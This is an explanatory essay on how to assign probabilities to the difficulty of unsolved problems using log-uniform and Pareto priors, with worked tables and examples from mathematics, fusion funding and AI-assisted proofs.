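# Log-uniform difficulty priors and the record of how hard unsolved problems turned out to be

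## What it means not to know how hard a problem is

The difficulty of an unsolved problem is the amount of work needed to solve it. People can estimate that amount fairly well in advance for some tasks, but for others they cannot say whether it is closer to ten researcher-years or ten thousand. Owen Cotton-Barratt drew this contrast in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014. Giving a laptop to every child would be hard, but a planner could work out roughly what it would take. Nobody can do the same for building an economically efficient fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, or writing down a concrete description of human values. The uncertainty for these problems spans more than a factor of ten.

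This matters because governments, funders and researchers have to divide money and time among problems. A common method is to rank projects by benefit per unit of cost, but this doesn't work when nobody knows the cost. People still choose, and a funder who backs fusion but not number theory has implicitly judged how hard each is, perhaps badly.

### Repeated tasks and one-off problems

The laptop programme has a predictable cost because it repeats one task many times. If a laptop costs between $150 and $300 to buy and deliver, and between one and two billion children need one, the total is between $150 billion and $600 billion. That range is wide for a budget, but it spans only a factor of four. Repetition also evens out errors. In Cotton-Barratt's example, an editor can guess moderately well how long one page of proofreading will take, and much better how long a book of 100,000 words will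 take, because the slow pages and the quick ones balance.

Research problems mostly lack this structure. Each has to be solved only once, and solving it again is then trivial. There may be no class of similar tasks to compare it with. Splitting the problem into parts is of limited help, because nearly all of the difficulty may lie in one part.

The Goldbach conjecture is a good example. It was proposed in 1742 and states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to about four billion billion, but that doesn't show how hard it is to prove. In 2018 a user of MathOverflow, a question site for mathematicians, proposed a weaker version, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Primes meet this condition because they have exactly one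 prime factor, but so do numbers such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3). In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved the weaker version for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming another unproved conjecture, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra produced a computer-checked proof without either restriction in September 2026. The original conjecture was still open. The report suggests that the new theorem could lead to a proof of it, and that may be right. But almost all of the difficulty may also lie in requiring the two numbers to be prime, in which case the theorem brings a proof only slightly closer.

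Fusion looks more like engineering, and companies do estimate how much funding it needs. In 2026 the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, asked 56 of them how much each would need to make a fusion power plant commercially viable. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) reports answers from $100 million to $10.9 billion, a factor of about 109. The 2025 question was how much more investment each company needed for its first pilot plant. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025) gives a wider range for that, from $3 million to $12.5 billion, a factor of more than 4,000.

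These figures are only loose evidence about the difficulty of fusion. Each firm answered for its own design, so some of the spread reflects real differences between machines. A firm that names a price also presumably assumes that its design will work, and the technology is still unproven at commercial scale (Marshall 2026, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*). The total cost of solving the problem includes whatever investors spend on designs that fail, but adding the firms' answers together does not give that total. The 2025 answers came to $77 billion, and the survey's report cautioned against treating the sum as the investment required, because the industry would consolidate around fewer leading firms.

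Many real projects combine a problem of unknown difficulty with work that is easy to estimate. Protecting a population from a new disease might require discovering a vaccine, which could be easy or nearly hopeless, and then running a vaccination campaign with a predictable budget. That budget is the minimum for the total cost. Cotton-Barratt also considered the reverse case, in which a slow, repetitive method is sure to work and the only doubt is whether a quicker one exists. The effort required by the known method is then the maximum. In both cases people know something about the scale of the problem, and their estimates should cluster near the bound.

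### Difficulty as a threshold

Let D be the difficulty of a problem, meaning the total effort needed to solve it, in a unit such as researcher-years or dollars. Let z be the cumulative effort put into the problem so far, in the same unit. Cotton-Barratt's threshold model assumes that the problem is completely unsolved while z is less than D and completely solved once z reaches D.

Drilling for water is similar. The water lies at some depth D, and the crew has drilled z metres. The hole is dry while z is less than D and becomes a well when z reaches D, so a graph of success against z is a single step. The crew doesn't know where the step is before they strike water. Their chance of having struck water by a given depth therefore rises gradually with depth, because a deeper hole covers more of the depths where the water might be.

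The model ignores luck and treats researchers and dollars as interchangeable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged this and expected that a fuller treatment would change little, but the essay gives no argument for this. Leaving out partial success is more serious. A drug that helps half of its patients is worth a good deal, but the threshold model counts it as either a solution or nothing. Cotton-Barratt accepted, in reply to readers of the Global Priorities Project essay, that success is not always well described as all-or-nothing.

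Another reader asked how long one should expect to practise a Harry Potter spell before it works. Some problems, like this one, have no solution and therefore no finite D. Cotton-Barratt's answer was to apply the model assuming the problem is solvable, then multiply the result by the probability p that it is. If p is one half, work on the problem is worth half what it would be if a solution were certain to exist.

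### Ignorance and chance

On this picture, D is a fixed quantity that nobody knows, and probabilities attached to it describe someone's information about it. The depth of the water does not change while the crew drills. If the foreman gives even odds of striking it within 50 metres, those odds reflect the foreman's information, and a geologist with a better map could reasonably give different odds for the same hole.

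The distinction affects what people should learn from failure. If a machine draws a fresh lottery ticket each year, with known odds of one in a hundred, then after a century of losing tickets the odds for next year are still one in a hundred. If a problem has a fixed but unknown D, each year of failed work rules out some of the values D might have had, and their probability moves to the larger values that remain. In statistics, the hazard is the chance of a solution in the next unit of time or effort, given that none has come so far. The hazard is constant for the lottery machine, but for a problem of unknown difficulty it depends on how much effort has already failed and on what people believed about D at the outset.

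Those initial beliefs are the prior, a probability distribution that represents how likely someone thought each possibility was before considering a given piece of evidence. Here the evidence is the record of work on the problem, so the prior describes how hard the problem would have looked before anyone worked on it.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed, shows how far such beliefs can be from the facts. In May 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) described it as a problem that hardly anyone was working on. Six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. The hypothesis had been true or false all along, but it is less clear whether the effort needed to prove it had also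 been fixed. If a machine did most of the remaining work, it would be odd to say that the proof was a certain number of researcher-years away in May. A fixed D makes sense only if human and machine effort can be measured in one unit, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

### Why the choice of scale matters

Suppose we know only that a problem's difficulty lies between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. A uniform prior could express this ignorance by giving equal probability to equal differences, so the difficulty is as likely to fall between 1 and 1,001 as between 500,000 and 501,000. A log-uniform prior could also express it, but by giving equal probability to equal ratios, so 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100. The two priors divide probability very differently among the six factors of ten in the range.

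| Difficulty in researcher-years | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.0009% | 16.7% |
| 10 to 100 | 0.009% | 16.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.09% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.9% | 16.7% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 9% | 16.7% |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 90% | 16.7% |

The uniform prior implies strong opinions about the problem, though it can seem modest because it treats every value alike. Someone who adopts it is 90% confident that the problem needs more than 100,000 researcher-years, and 99% confident that it needs more than 10,000. Nothing known about the problem supports that confidence. It comes from the upper bound, which was a guess. Raising the guess from 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 lowers the chance that 1,000 researcher-years will be enough from 0.1% to 0.01% under the uniform prior, but only from 50% to 43% under the log-uniform prior.

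A funder deciding whether to pay for the first 1,000 researcher-years would therefore put the chance of success at about 1 in 1,000 under the uniform prior and 1 in 2 under the log-uniform prior. If those researcher-years pass without a solution, and nobody learns anything else from them, the chance of solving the problem in the next one is about 1 in 999,000 under the uniform prior and about 1 in 6,900 under the log-uniform prior.

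The log-uniform prior also has a median far below its mean. The median is 1,000 researcher-years, so the problem is as likely to be easier than that as harder. The mean is about 72,000, because the small chance of a very hard problem raises the average so much. Under the uniform prior, both figures are about 500,000. The fusion survey shows a similar but smaller gap. The median answer in 2025 was $700 million, according to World Nuclear News, while the Nuclear Industry Association puts that year's average at $2.6 billion.

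Cotton-Barratt proposed a rough test for whether someone is ignorant enough for this to apply. A person does not know the order of magnitude of D if they put no more than 30% of their credence between X and 10X, whatever the value of X. The 30% is adjustable, and a stricter test would use a lower figure. The log-uniform prior in the table passes because it puts a sixth of its probability in each factor of ten, while the uniform prior fails because it puts 90% in the top one. Any log-uniform prior must cover a factor of about 2,150 or more to pass, since a narrower range puts more than 30% in some factor of ten.

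The laptop programme, with its factor of four, falls far short of the test. Fusion comes closer. If the companies' 2026 answers marked the limits of what a plant could cost, a log-uniform prior over them would put almost half the probability within a single factor of ten, and fusion would count as a problem of roughly known scale. The 2025 range puts about 28% there, which just passes the test. Neither range allows for the chance that every current design fails, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than both.

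None of this shows that the log-uniform prior is the right way to express ignorance of scale. Showing that takes both an argument about what a state of ignorance should look like and evidence about how hard problems have turned out to be.

### Where the question bites, and what could answer it

Many people ask how hard an unsolved problem is because they care about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* treats it as an open question what such systems should be aligned with. *Learning Theory*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that a model can do well in training and still act unsafely in a different setting. Nobody knows whether the remaining work will take a few more years at the present rate or many times the effort researchers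 have made so far.

Several kinds of record bear on how widely difficulty varies. Dated lists of famous conjectures show how many were resolved in each decade and how many are still open. Trials of AI systems on fixed lists of open problems come closer to a controlled experiment, because the list exists before the work starts. Records of large projects allow a comparison of the original estimate with the final cost. Historians have traced technical goals that people reached suddenly, goals pursued for generations without success, and problems that turned out to be impossible or badly posed. Surveys and forecasts test whether experts can judge difficulty better than someone who starts from ignorance. Most of these sources measure years, however, while D measures effort, and a conjecture that stayed open for a century may have had three people working on it or a thousand.

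## Theory: why ignorance of scale suggests a log-uniform prior

If someone has no idea how hard a problem is, their beliefs about its difficulty shouldn't depend on the unit they use for effort. Researcher-years and researcher-days, for example, measure it equally well. This requirement rules out almost every prior.

### Changing the unit

Let f(D) be a probability density, so that the chance of the difficulty lying in a narrow range of width dD is f(D) dD. Suppose Anna measures difficulty in researcher-years and Ben measures it in researcher-days, with q = 365 days to the year. A problem of difficulty D for Anna has difficulty qD for Ben, and a range one unit wide on her scale is q units wide on his. If they agree about the problem itself, Ben's density g must satisfy

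g(qD) = f(D) / q.

If neither of them knows anything about the scale of the problem, their two curves should also have the same shape, because a difference would mean that their beliefs favored one unit over the other. So g must be a constant multiple of f for every choice of unit. The only smooth curves with that property are power laws, f(D) = A·Dⁿ, where A and n are constants.

Under a power law with exponent n, relative probabilities depend only on ratios. The range from 10 to 100 is 10ⁿ⁺¹ times as likely as the range from 1 to 10, whether the unit is a year or a day. If n is −1, every factor of ten is equally likely. If n is −1.5, each factor of ten is about a third as likely as the one below it, and if n is −0.5, each is about three times as likely. A scale-free prior can therefore still favour easy problems or hard ones.

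One way to remove the lean is to require the constant A to be the same in every unit as well, which makes f and g the same function. Converting A·Dⁿ to Ben's unit divides the constant by qⁿ⁺¹, which leaves A unchanged only if n = −1. The density is then A/D, which is the log-uniform prior, and the probability that D lies between a and b is proportional to ln(b/a).

The physicist Edwin Jaynes made nearly this argument in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He imagined two observers who time the same random events with watches that run at different speeds. Neither knows the time scale, and Jaynes held that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Their priors for the event rate λ must then be the same function, which is proportional to 1/λ.

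However, it is hard to insist that A stay the same if its value has no meaning. The total weight under A/D is infinite, so no value of A makes the probabilities add up to one, and doubling A changes no relative probability.

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge astronomer and geophysicist whom Jaynes credited with the rule, chose −1 for different reasons. Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, first compared the weight that a power law with exponent n puts below some fixed value with the weight it puts above. If n is greater than −1, the weight above is infinite and the weight below is finite, which amounts to certainty that the quantity exceeds any given number. If n is less than −1, it amounts to certainty that the quantity is smaller than any given number. Both weights are infinite only when n is −1, which leaves their ratio undefined, and Jeffreys took this to be the right way to express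 ignorance. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), a modern commentary on the book, calls the argument indefensible and criticizes Jeffreys for never distinguishing priors that add up to one from priors that don't. That seems fair, since a ratio of two infinities is a poor basis for choosing a prior.

Jeffreys's argument from reciprocals is better. A substance can be described by its density or by its specific volume, which is one divided by the density. Neither is more natural, and a uniform prior over one contradicts a uniform prior over the other. For an unsolved problem, 1/D is the fraction of the required effort that one researcher-year supplies. Someone who is ignorant of D is just as ignorant of 1/D, so the priors for both should have the same form. The arbitrary choice of unit already limits the prior to a power law, and a power law with exponent n for D becomes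 one with exponent −n − 2 for 1/D. The two exponents match only when n = −1. Squaring D, or raising it to any other power, leads to the same answer. This fixes the exponent without any appeal to the constant.

### Two ways to make the probabilities add up

The density 1/D over all positive numbers is not a probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite. It gives every factor of ten the same weight, and there are infinitely many of them both above and below 1. If the total had to be one, each factor of ten would get zero weight.

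The prior's infinite total did not trouble Jeffreys. He proposed to represent certainty by infinity instead of 1, and thought it would be a remarkable coincidence for a wholly unknown quantity to fall in some arbitrary finite range. Jaynes took the infinite total as a sign that the prior is an idealisation. No earthly problem looks the same when the scale changes from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy, so people always know something about scale, and the argument applies only within the range where they don't. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, a guide for physicists, likewise treats 1/D as the limit of a proper prior that extends over several orders of magnitude.

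This hardly matters in a laboratory, because the measurements soon outweigh the prior. Jeffreys noted that cutting the prior off makes a negligible difference when the observed spread of the data lies well inside the cutoffs. An unsolved problem provides no such measurements. We know only from its history that D is greater than the effort z made so far. This removes the infinite weight at the low end but leaves the infinite weight at the high end, so how one repairs the prior matters a great deal for difficulty.

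Cotton-Barratt's repair in the Global Priorities Project essay was the box model. One chooses a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y, keeps the 1/D shape between them, and divides by the total weight, which is ln(y/x). The chance that a problem yields by the time cumulative effort reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

The name comes from the graph, which is a flat-topped box when difficulty is on a logarithmic scale.

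The other repair uses a steeper power law, with exponent −(1 + α) for some α greater than zero. Its weight is infinite only near zero, and past failure rules that region out. This leaves a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds some larger amount t, given that it exceeds z, is (z/t) to the power α. The distribution favours easier problems, more strongly for larger α, but the argument from units cannot determine α. The median difficulty is twice the effort already made if α is 1, and about a thousand times that effort if α is 0.1. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate α from a broad class of already solved problems.

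He took the Pareto model from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), which applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Fallenstein and Mennen tried to forecast when researchers would see clearly how much work remained, not when AGI itself would arrive. In a passage reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), they compared that moment to a plane starting to taxi to the runway.

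They concluded that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median does. Suppose work on a problem began 50 years ago, and the median date for a solution is 50 years from now. A Pareto distribution with α = 1 gives a 17% chance of a solution in the next ten years. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 15 years gives about 0.4%.

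Fallenstein and Mennen supported the Pareto form partly by dimensional analysis (the argument from units) and partly by supposing that the hazard is constant but unknown. If each researcher-year has the same small chance λ of success, the chance of no success in t researcher-years is e^(−λt). Starting with a prior over λ proportional to λ^(α−1), updating on z failed researcher-years and averaging over λ gives exactly the Pareto formula above. A uniform prior over λ, the kind Pierre-Simon Laplace used for an unknown chance, gives α = 1. Jaynes's prior for an unknown rate, 1/λ, gives α = 0, which is the 1/D density again.

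The calculation also gives a reason for Cotton-Barratt's view that leaving luck out of the threshold model changes little. D has the same distribution whether a problem has a fixed but unknown threshold or is solved by chance at an unknown rate, provided the ignorance is about scale in both cases.

### Smooth beliefs without complete ignorance

Few people are completely ignorant about a problem they care about. They have some evidence, vague analogies and a sense of how the field is going, but could not write down the distribution these imply. Cotton-Barratt had a more modest argument for them, which starts from his test that no factor of ten may hold more than 30% of a person's credence. He added that their beliefs should be fairly smooth, since uncertainty blurs sharp features, and will usually have a single peak. A smooth curve that cannot be narrow on a logarithmic scale cannot be steep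 there either, so over a short stretch it is close to flat, and therefore close to log-uniform.

A lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, shows how good the approximation is. The narrowest one that passes the 30% test has a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. Its height falls to 74% of the peak at ten times the median, about half at thirty times, and 31% at a hundred times. The curve is symmetric, so it stays within a factor of two of its peak across the central three orders of magnitude, which hold about three quarters of the probability. Further out, the log-uniform approximation gets steadily worse.

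The argument depends on smoothness as much as on the 30% limit. Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, each with a 25% chance of being the one that works with the least effort, and the effort each requires is well understood: 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million researcher-years. No factor of ten holds more than 25% of the probability, so these beliefs pass the test, but they form four spikes with nothing between them. Cotton-Barratt allowed for this by excluding cases where people have specific, distinct ideas about how the task might be done. Fusion may be such a case, because companies are pursuing particular machines with particular costs.

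### Why difficulties might really spread this way

These arguments concern what people should believe when they know little. Jeffreys stated explicitly that his rules express ignorance, not how often different values occur in the world. A funder choosing among a hundred problems would also like to know whether their difficulties really are spread over many orders of magnitude. At least two mechanisms would spread them this way.

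In the first, difficulty is a product of many factors. The effort to find a drug might be the number of compounds chemists have to screen, times the tests per compound, times the repeats needed to make a test reliable, times the hours per repeat. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so difficulty tends towards a lognormal distribution. Its width depends on how uncertain the factors are. Passing the 30% test takes 19 factors if each has a standard deviation of a factor of two, or eight if the standard deviation is a factor of three.

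Adding parts has the opposite effect, because errors in their estimates partly cancel, as they do when estimating how long it takes to proofread a book. Parts multiply when one determines how many times people must repeat another. This happens more in research than in routine work, because when an idea fails, people must repeat the later steps with a new one.

The second mechanism is search through a tree of possibilities. Suppose a solution is a sequence of choices with ten options at each step. There are ten sequences of length one, a hundred of length two and a million of length six. If the solution is equally likely to lie at any depth from one to six, the effort to find it is equally likely to be about 10, 100 or any other power of ten up to a million, which is close to a log-uniform distribution. Combining known techniques is similar. A mathematician with 50 techniques can form 1,225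 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four, so each extra technique the solution needs, up to four, multiplies the search by more than ten.

The result depends on assumptions about depth and skill. If each level has an even chance of being the last one needed, the chance that the solution lies deeper than level d is (1/2)^d, while the effort to reach that level is 10^d. Difficulty then has a Pareto tail with α of about 0.3. An expert who can discard eight of the ten options at each step faces at most 64 sequences at depth six instead of a million, and the range from depth one to depth six shrinks to a factor of 32, which is too narrow to pass the 30% test.

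Both mechanisms are plausible and produce wide spreads, but they give different shapes: a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a flat box or a power-law tail. The shapes are hard to tell apart near the middle and differ most for very hard problems. We would need measurements to tell which, if any, is closest to the truth.

### Which quantity to be ignorant about

The log-uniform prior keeps its form when D becomes 1/D or D squared, but other changes of variable alter it. The simplest example is adding a constant. Suppose a vaccination programme needs 1,000 researcher-years of predictable work, plus a discovery whose difficulty is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The whole programme then has a 50% chance of taking less than 2,000. Applying the log-uniform prior to the total instead, between 1,001 and 1,001,000, gives a chance of only 10%, even though both calculations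 follow the same rule.

Counting steps causes a similar disagreement. Someone might spread credence evenly over the number of lemmas in a proof. This gives a uniform prior over D if each lemma takes the same amount of work, but a log-uniform one if each lemma multiplies the search by ten.

Jaynes accepted that no prior can keep its form under every change of variable. He held that the log-uniform prior applies to quantities that set a scale, not to every positive quantity, and that whoever uses it has to specify which changes leave the problem essentially the same. For difficulty, this suggests applying the prior to the part of the job whose scale is unknown and adding the predictable part afterwards. The vaccination example then has a clear answer, the even chance. But someone still has to decide which part is which, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

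Choosing between time and effort is harder. If the cumulative effort in a field doubles every ten years, a log-uniform prior over effort makes the solution equally likely to arrive in each decade, while a log-uniform prior over years since the work began makes it only as likely to arrive in years 20 to 40 as in years 10 to 20. Fallenstein and Mennen modelled time. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a later report on when AGI might arrive, also accounts for the number of researchers and the computing power they use. Effort is the better choice if research solves problems, since a year in which nobody works on a problem brings it no closer to a solution.

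### Whether ignorance is a probability at all

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argued in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance, and that searching for the right one is a mistake.

Part of Norton's case is that Jaynes's two observers are not in the same state of knowledge, because they know how their units are related. If one measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the first will get a number 60 times smaller, so swapping the observers changes something. The same is true of Anna and Ben, so the argument relies on a judgement of plausibility and is not a strict proof. The judgement still seems reasonable for difficulties well inside the plausible range, where knowing that a year has 365 days gives neither of them a reason to favour one factor of ten over the next.

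Norton preferred to rely on perfect symmetries, such as a mixture in which the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. Exchanging the words "water" and "wine" turns the ratio into its reciprocal and changes nothing else. A log-uniform prior is unchanged by this exchange, but so is any prior that is symmetric about a ratio of 1 on a logarithmic scale, including a bell curve. The exchange therefore singles out the log-uniform prior only after the argument from units, whose symmetry is imperfect, has reduced the candidates to power laws.

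His main objection is that greater ignorance brings more symmetries, which eventually contradict one another. If someone knows only that a quantity v lies between 0 and 1, replacing v by 1 − v or by 1 − √(2v − v²) leaves that description unchanged. Each replacement undoes itself when repeated. If the probabilities must also stay the same under both replacements, the chance that v is below 0.5 has to equal both the chance that it is above 0.5 and the chance that it is above 0.134. The range from 0.134 to 0.5 must then have zero probability. Starting from values other than 0.5 gives the same result for every other range, so no probability distribution satisfies both requirements.

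Norton concluded that a completely ignorant person should give the same degree of belief to every statement that logic neither proves nor disproves, and that this degree is not a number. Such a person would believe "D is below 10" and "D is below 100,000" equally. The log-uniform prior between 1 and 1,000,000 gives them probabilities of 17% and 83%, and someone who knew nothing would have no grounds for those figures.

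This is a persuasive account of knowing nothing, but a person who adopts the box model knows that D is an amount of effort, that multiplying it by a constant is a natural change while Norton's square-root formula is not, and roughly where the plausible range ends. Norton's alternative would also be of little use to a funder, who could not even say that 100,000 researcher-years were more likely to succeed than ten.

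The cutoffs are a more practical weakness of the box model, because x and y are judgements and the results depend on them.

| Lowest difficulty x (researcher-years) | Highest difficulty y (researcher-years) | Chance that 1,000 researcher-years are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 60% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 33% |
| 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 25% |

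*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) replies to Norton that an ignorant person can hold a family of distributions instead of a single one, which philosophers call imprecise credence. Someone who finds every row of the table reasonable would then say only that the chance of success is between 25% and 60%. A funder who needs at least a 20% chance can go ahead, because every row gives a higher one. A funder who needs 40% can't tell whether the chance is high enough until they learn enough about the problem to rule out some of the rows.

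## Theory: what past failure says about the next stretch of work

Often people know only a rough range for an unsolved problem's difficulty and how much work has failed to solve it. Under either the box model or the Pareto distribution, this is enough to calculate the chance that the next researcher-year, or the next doubling of effort, will solve it.

### Removing the values that failure rules out

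Failure up to z removes every difficulty below z from the prior and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add to one again. Caves (2000) derived the same rule for durations in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Finding that something has lasted a given time rules out shorter durations and leaves the relative probabilities of the longer ones unchanged.

In the box model, the slope of the success curve ln(z/x)/ln(y/x) is 1/(z ln(y/x)), which is the chance, judged before any work starts, that one particular unit of effort will be the one that solves the problem. Once the work up to z has failed, the box runs from z to y instead of from x to y, and the chance that one more unit succeeds is

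1 / (z ln(y/z)).

If the range is 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, the chance at the outset that researcher-year 1,001 will solve the problem is about 1 in 13,800. If the first 1,000 fail, the chance doubles to about 1 in 6,900, because there was a 50% chance that the problem would be solved in those years. A funder who uses the 1-in-13,800 figure to set a stopping point in advance will stop too early, because they will pay for researcher-year 1,001 only if the first 1,000 have failed.

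The chance that one more researcher-year will solve the problem still falls as work goes on. It is about 1 in 115 after ten failed researcher-years, 1 in 920 after a hundred and 1 in 46,000 after ten thousand.

In the Pareto model, the chance that D exceeds t is (z/t)^α, so one more unit of effort has a chance of α/z of solving the problem, which also falls as effort accumulates. The two models agree about the next unit when α = 1/ln(y/z), so a box with y a thousand times z corresponds to an α of about 0.145. Cotton-Barratt thought people would find y easier to estimate than α, because y is a difficulty and α is only an exponent.

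### The chance from a doubling

Each researcher-year adds a smaller fraction to the total as the total grows, so it is easier to think in doublings. The chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds is ln 2/ln(y/z) in the box model and 1 − 2^(−α) under a Pareto distribution. This chance rises with each failed doubling in the box model but stays the same under a Pareto distribution, because the Pareto formula doesn't contain z.

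| Highest difficulty as a multiple of effort so far (y/z) | Next doubling, box model | Next doubling, Pareto with α = 0.145 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 15% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 30% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 9.6% |

The rise is an artefact of the hard upper limit. The box model assigns zero probability to difficulties above y, so if effort reaches half of y without success, the next doubling is certain to succeed. Even the chance per researcher-year starts to climb once z passes 37% of y. But y was only a guess at the highest plausible difficulty. Someone who had seen 500,000 researcher-years fail would raise that guess rather than expect certain success within the next 500,000.

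*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses a Sherlock Holmes story that fits the box model. Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each empty bust makes the next more promising, and if the first five are empty, the last is certain to hold it. A searcher who started with only even odds that the pearl was in one of the six would, after five empty busts, put the chance for the last at 1 in 7.

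One remedy is to reserve some probability for difficulties above y. Coefficient Giving did this in a log-uniform model of the computing power needed for AGI. The model spread 80% of the probability evenly over 20 factors of ten and kept the other 20% for values beyond that range, so each factor of ten began with a 4% chance. After past work ruled out 2.7 of them, the chance for each of the others rose to only about 4.5%. The box model is safest when y is far above z, because the exact value of y matters least there.

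### The rule of even odds

A popular shortcut sets α to 1, which gives every doubling a 50% chance. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, discusses this as a rule about lifetimes. Something that has lasted t years has a one-in-two chance of reaching 2t and a one-in-three chance of reaching 3t. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend the same formula for events that have never happened. In their example of a region with no earthquakes in the past decade, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next decade if each trial lasts a decade, and 48% if each lasts a year. The chance approaches 50% as the trials get shorter.

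Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. Research problems often fit that description. If a mathematician had spent one week on the Goldbach conjecture and knew nothing of earlier attempts, the formula would give even odds of a proof by the end of the second week.

A log-uniform prior does not by itself imply α = 1, though an argument by Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, appears to show that it does. Gott started with a prior proportional to 1/T for the total lifetime T of something. He then multiplied by another 1/T, because an observer arrives at a random moment and a longer lifetime makes any particular age less likely. This gives a Pareto distribution with α = 1. However, a random visitor is also more likely to find a long-lasting thing still in progress, in proportion to T, and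 the two effects cancel. Caves concluded that learning the age only rules out shorter lifetimes. A log-uniform prior for difficulty therefore stays log-uniform above z, and anyone who wants to use α = 1 needs separate evidence for it. If y is a thousand times z, the chance for the next doubling is 50% with α = 1 and 10% with the log-uniform prior.

### Problems that may have no solution

So far D has been finite. Let q be the probability, before work starts, that the problem cannot be solved at all. Failure up to z is then certain if the problem is impossible, and has probability ln(y/z)/ln(y/x) if it is solvable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of impossibility after failure is

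q / (q + (1 − q) · ln(y/z)/ln(y/x)).

If the range spans six orders of magnitude and q starts at 20%, then q rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, after the first three orders of magnitude pass without a solution. The next doubling of work would have a 10% chance of success if the problem were certainly solvable, so its actual chance is two thirds of that, or 6.7%.

| Orders of magnitude used up, out of six | Chance the problem is impossible | Chance the next doubling succeeds |
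|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 23% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 27% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 43% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 12.0% |

Falk and colleagues use the example of a letter to explain why both columns rise. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen from 80% to 33%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, because only one drawer is left. But in the box model, each drawer takes ten times as much work to search as the one before, so the chance per researcher-year falls even as the chance per drawer rises. With q at 20% and this range, the chance per researcher-year falls all the way to y, so the late climb that the hard limit produced disappears.

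The sooner one expected success, the more quickly failure should lead one to suspect that the problem is impossible. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1, two doublings without success are enough to raise q from 20% to 50%. Under the log-uniform prior over six orders of magnitude, which gives more weight to the problem being very hard, the same increase takes four and a half orders of magnitude, or about 15 doublings.

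The starting value of q has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of problems that turned out to be impossible. It is also easy to count the same failures twice. Cotton-Barratt, replying to a reader of the Global Priorities Project essay, suggested estimating the chance of impossibility directly from present information. That estimate already accounts for past failures, so putting it through the formula would count them again.

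### When to give up

If a solution were worth 5,000 researcher-years, a funder using the box model with q at 20% should stop after about 450, when the chance that one more researcher-year will solve the problem falls below 1 in 5,000. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their model, a researcher chooses which projects to examine in each period. At most one project can succeed, all are equally likely to be the right one, and their costs rise without limit. If the search is worth starting, the researcher should never stop before succeeding.

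The reason is that failure makes each remaining project more likely to be the right one. Suppose the researcher plans to stop at a project that is only just worth its cost. Once everything up to that project has failed, the next one, which costs barely more, is worth examining. If no solution exists, the researcher searches forever but examines fewer and fewer projects in each period.

The conflict with the box model is smaller than it looks, because Benkert and Letina measure persistence by how long a search lasts. In their model, no project above a certain cost is ever worth examining, so total effort stays below a fixed ceiling even if the search never ends. They advise being slow to call a persistent researcher stubborn, which seems reasonable for someone who puts in a little less effort each year. That advice doesn't support a programme that keeps up the same level of effort.

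### What the update assumes

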